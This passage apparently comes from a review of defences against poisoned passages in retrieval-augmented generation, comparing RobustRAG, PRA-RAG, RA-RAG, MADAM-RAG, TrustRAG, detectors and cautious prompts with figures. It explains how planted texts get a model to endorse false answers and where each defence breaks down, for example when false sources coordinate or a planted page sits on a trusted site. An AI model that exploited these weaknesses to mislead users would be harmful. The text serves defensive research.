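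In Xiang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG was 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG because it answers from each passage separately. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each of the ten prompts is short. Without an attack, keyword voting did not lower Mistral's accuracy on the free-text news questions, but it lowered GPT-3.5's from 65% to 56%. It also lowered Mistral's scores for written biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100, probably because a list of keywords omits much of what a longer answer needs.

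### Reading passages in groups

A model that reads one passage at a time can't combine facts from two of them. RobustRAG can instead divide the passages into groups and take one answer from each, but one planted passage may then control its group's vote. With groups of three, ten passages make four groups, so two planted passages in different groups can control half the votes. RobustRAG can therefore lose its guarantee when 20% of the passages are planted, even if all the others are correct. However, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy on the news questions for a version of RobustRAG that combines the model's word probabilities.

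Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, face a similar trade-off. Their method forms every possible subset of n passages from the k retrieved ones and represents each subset as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors and builds the model's input from the subset at its centre. The method requires most subsets to contain no planted passage:

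number of ways to choose n passages from the k − m genuine ones > half the number of ways to choose n from all k

Eight passages form 56 subsets of three. One planted passage leaves 35 clean subsets, but two leave only 20. The condition that most subsets be clean therefore holds when 12.5% of the passages are planted, but fails at 25%. With smaller subsets, it would hold at a higher share.

Tan and colleagues report that in one test, with 20% of the retrieved passages planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. They prove a limit on how far planted passages can shift the chosen vector, but not that the final answer is correct. The proof also counts every genuine passage as clean, whether or not it answers the question. If the answer is a year and the clean passages discuss only paint and tickets, a result close to their average meaning won't supply it.

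### Finding more evidence and debating it

Weller and colleagues tried to find more true passages instead of changing how the model combines passages. Their program rewords the question and searches again, because other articles may state the same fact and an attacker may have missed them. It then measures confidence in an answer by how many retrieved passages contain it. This raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points at some levels of poisoning.

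The method works best for facts that many pages repeat. Under the voting rule, new true passages raise c, so the attacker needs a larger m. But if only one page in the corpus gives the correct answer, rewording the question can't find a second. Rewording may also retrieve more planted passages, since a text that closely matches the original question will often match a reworded version too.

MADAM-RAG, the debate method introduced with the RAMDocs dataset, gives each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies defend their answers over several rounds, and another model call combines the results instead of simply counting answers. A well-supported minority answer can therefore be kept, which matters when a question has two true answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, the method raised accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on FaithEval, a set of questions with false or misleading documents.

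On RAMDocs, however, debate reduced but did not eliminate the harm from uneven evidence. Debate also requires many model calls, with at least 15 for five documents and three rounds, not counting those that combine the answers.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

A true answer can win with fewer votes if its sources are more reliable and their votes count for more. Hwang and colleagues' method, RA-RAG, takes one answer from each source and estimates how reliable the source is without labelled correct answers. It first gives every source the same weight and answers 200 practice questions by vote. It then recalculates the weights based on how often each source agreed with the winning answer, and repeats the process until the weights stop changing.

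One question was which body of water the Gulf Stream flows through. Of six sources, two gave the Southern Ocean, one gave the Atlantic, two gave other wrong answers and one gave no answer. The Southern Ocean won an ordinary vote. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave the Southern Ocean at 36% and 54%, and that of the source that gave the Atlantic at 92%. With six sources, each source's weight is six times its reliability, minus one, so the Atlantic won the weighted vote by 4.5 to 3.4, even though four of the five answers were false.

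In a larger test, Hwang and colleagues used nine sources that were each either 90% or 10% reliable. Ordinary voting did worse than standard RAG when more than five sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG remained robust. But the unreliable sources chose independently among nine wrong answers, so they rarely agreed. If six of the nine agreed on the same false answers to the practice questions, they would win the first votes, and RA-RAG would then rate them as the most reliable. RA-RAG therefore still needs a majority of truthful sources when it estimates reliability if the false sources coordinate.

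A page planted on a normally reliable site would also receive that site's full weight, so an attacker could target a single question without affecting the practice questions.

RA-RAG limits computation by using only the four most reliable sources that have relevant documents, but it still needs a separate model call for each. It also discards an answer unless at least 90% of its words appear in the source's documents. This filter raised the rate of "I don't know" replies from 56% to 86% when the documents were irrelevant, which makes the reliability estimates more accurate but removes most of the correct votes the model made from memory.

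Credibility-aware attention weights passages inside the model instead of counting separate answers. Attention determines how much each part of the prompt influences the model's next word, and this method reduces it for passages with low credibility scores. In principle, it could work when most passages are false, but only if the scores are right. Hwang and colleagues point out that the scores come from a language model's own knowledge, which is least useful on questions where the model needs the documents.

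### Detectors that look for an outlier

Some detectors use search scores to flag planted passages, since PoisonedRAG texts usually score well above genuine ones. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the system abstain when there is an unusual gap between the scores. They set the threshold so that about 1% of clean result lists would trigger the detector.

On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, the detector caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the target answer. With five planted passages, it caught none of 96, because the planted passages filled all five places and had similar scores, leaving no gap to detect. Even when Dahal and Xiong allowed false alarms on 20% of clean lists, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 4 of the 96.

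The detector was less effective on Natural Questions, where it caught 32 of 64 outputs with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. It also caught only 10 of 27 on the split-knowledge questions, for which Dahal and Xiong wrote planted passages meant to work together with genuine ones. A high detection rate at 20% may therefore depend on how the attacker writes the text. The experiments don't include two, three or four planted passages, so they don't show at what share between 20% and 100% the detector stops working.

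### Relying on the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG first filters out passages that look planted, then has the model use its own knowledge to resolve any remaining contradictions, so it doesn't need most of the passages to be true. Dahal and Xiong compared an adapted version of TrustRAG with keyword voting and with a prompt that told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The table shows how many of 100 answers the judge model classified as endorsing the target.

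| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 77 | 42 | 59 |
| Keyword voting | 34 | 58 | 20 | 47 |
| Cautious prompt | 61 | 76 | 55 | 65 |
| TrustRAG | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

With one planted passage, keyword voting halved endorsements on Natural Questions but made almost no difference on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions need several passages, so a model reading one genuine passage alone often can't find the correct answer, and the only vote may have come from the planted passage. The keyword filter may also have removed nothing, since there were only five passages. Dahal and Xiong adapted each defence to a common set-up, so the original versions might perform differently.

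TrustRAG was the only one of the three that worked well with five planted passages. On HotpotQA, it reduced endorsements from 77 to 9 even though the model had no genuine passages to compare with the false ones. The questions came from public benchmarks, so the model may have known many of the answers or at least found the false answers implausible. Tan and colleagues note that TrustRAG is less effective when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise planted text. TrustRAG's limit may therefore depend more on how well the model knows the subject than on the share of false passages.

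TrustRAG also introduced some errors. Dahal and Xiong planted one false passage per HotpotQA question and read the 40 answers in which the target string appeared or disappeared when they turned the defence on. TrustRAG stopped the model from endorsing the false answer in 16 cases but caused it to endorse the false answer in 6 others.

A defence that reduces false answers can also reduce correct ones. Dahal and Xiong tested the defences on 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted passages. The judge confirmed 87 correct answers without a defence, 75 with keyword voting and only 29 with TrustRAG. However, it reached no verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's answers, compared with 80 without a defence. TrustRAG's replies were long, with a median of about 170 words, and many of the undecided ones may have been correct. Among the answers that were correct without a defence, the judge reached a verdict on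 25 under TrustRAG, and five of those had become wrong. In the same comparison on Natural Questions, keyword voting lost 17 of 73 correct answers.

### When a warning helps

Telling the model to be cautious made the results worse in three of the four columns above. Endorsements rose most, from 35 to 61, on HotpotQA with only one planted passage. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a sceptical prompt improved results slightly. The difference may be that this test listed the true answer among the options, while Dahal and Xiong's model had to write its own answer. Their model may have treated the planted passage as the most reliable because that passage answered the question most directly, but the experiment doesn't test this.

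A warning may be more useful to a research agent, which can look for other evidence before it answers. Zhu and colleagues told one such agent, DeerFlow, to treat retrieved claims as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence supported them. They also tested a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and corrected the report where necessary. Each task had up to three planted documents available. The table gives the lowest and highest adoption rates across three models.

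| Defence | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Instruction to verify claims | 37% | 57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Each defence reduced adoption for every model, but at least 15% of reports still endorsed the false conclusion when both were used. The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 57% with the instruction, 58% with the second agent and 62% with both. A second round of research also adds searches and model calls to a process that already uses many.

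The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the planted documents. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it sometimes found the false evidence again and treated it as confirmation. Running the same check on a collection without the planted documents would show how many of the remaining errors this causes.
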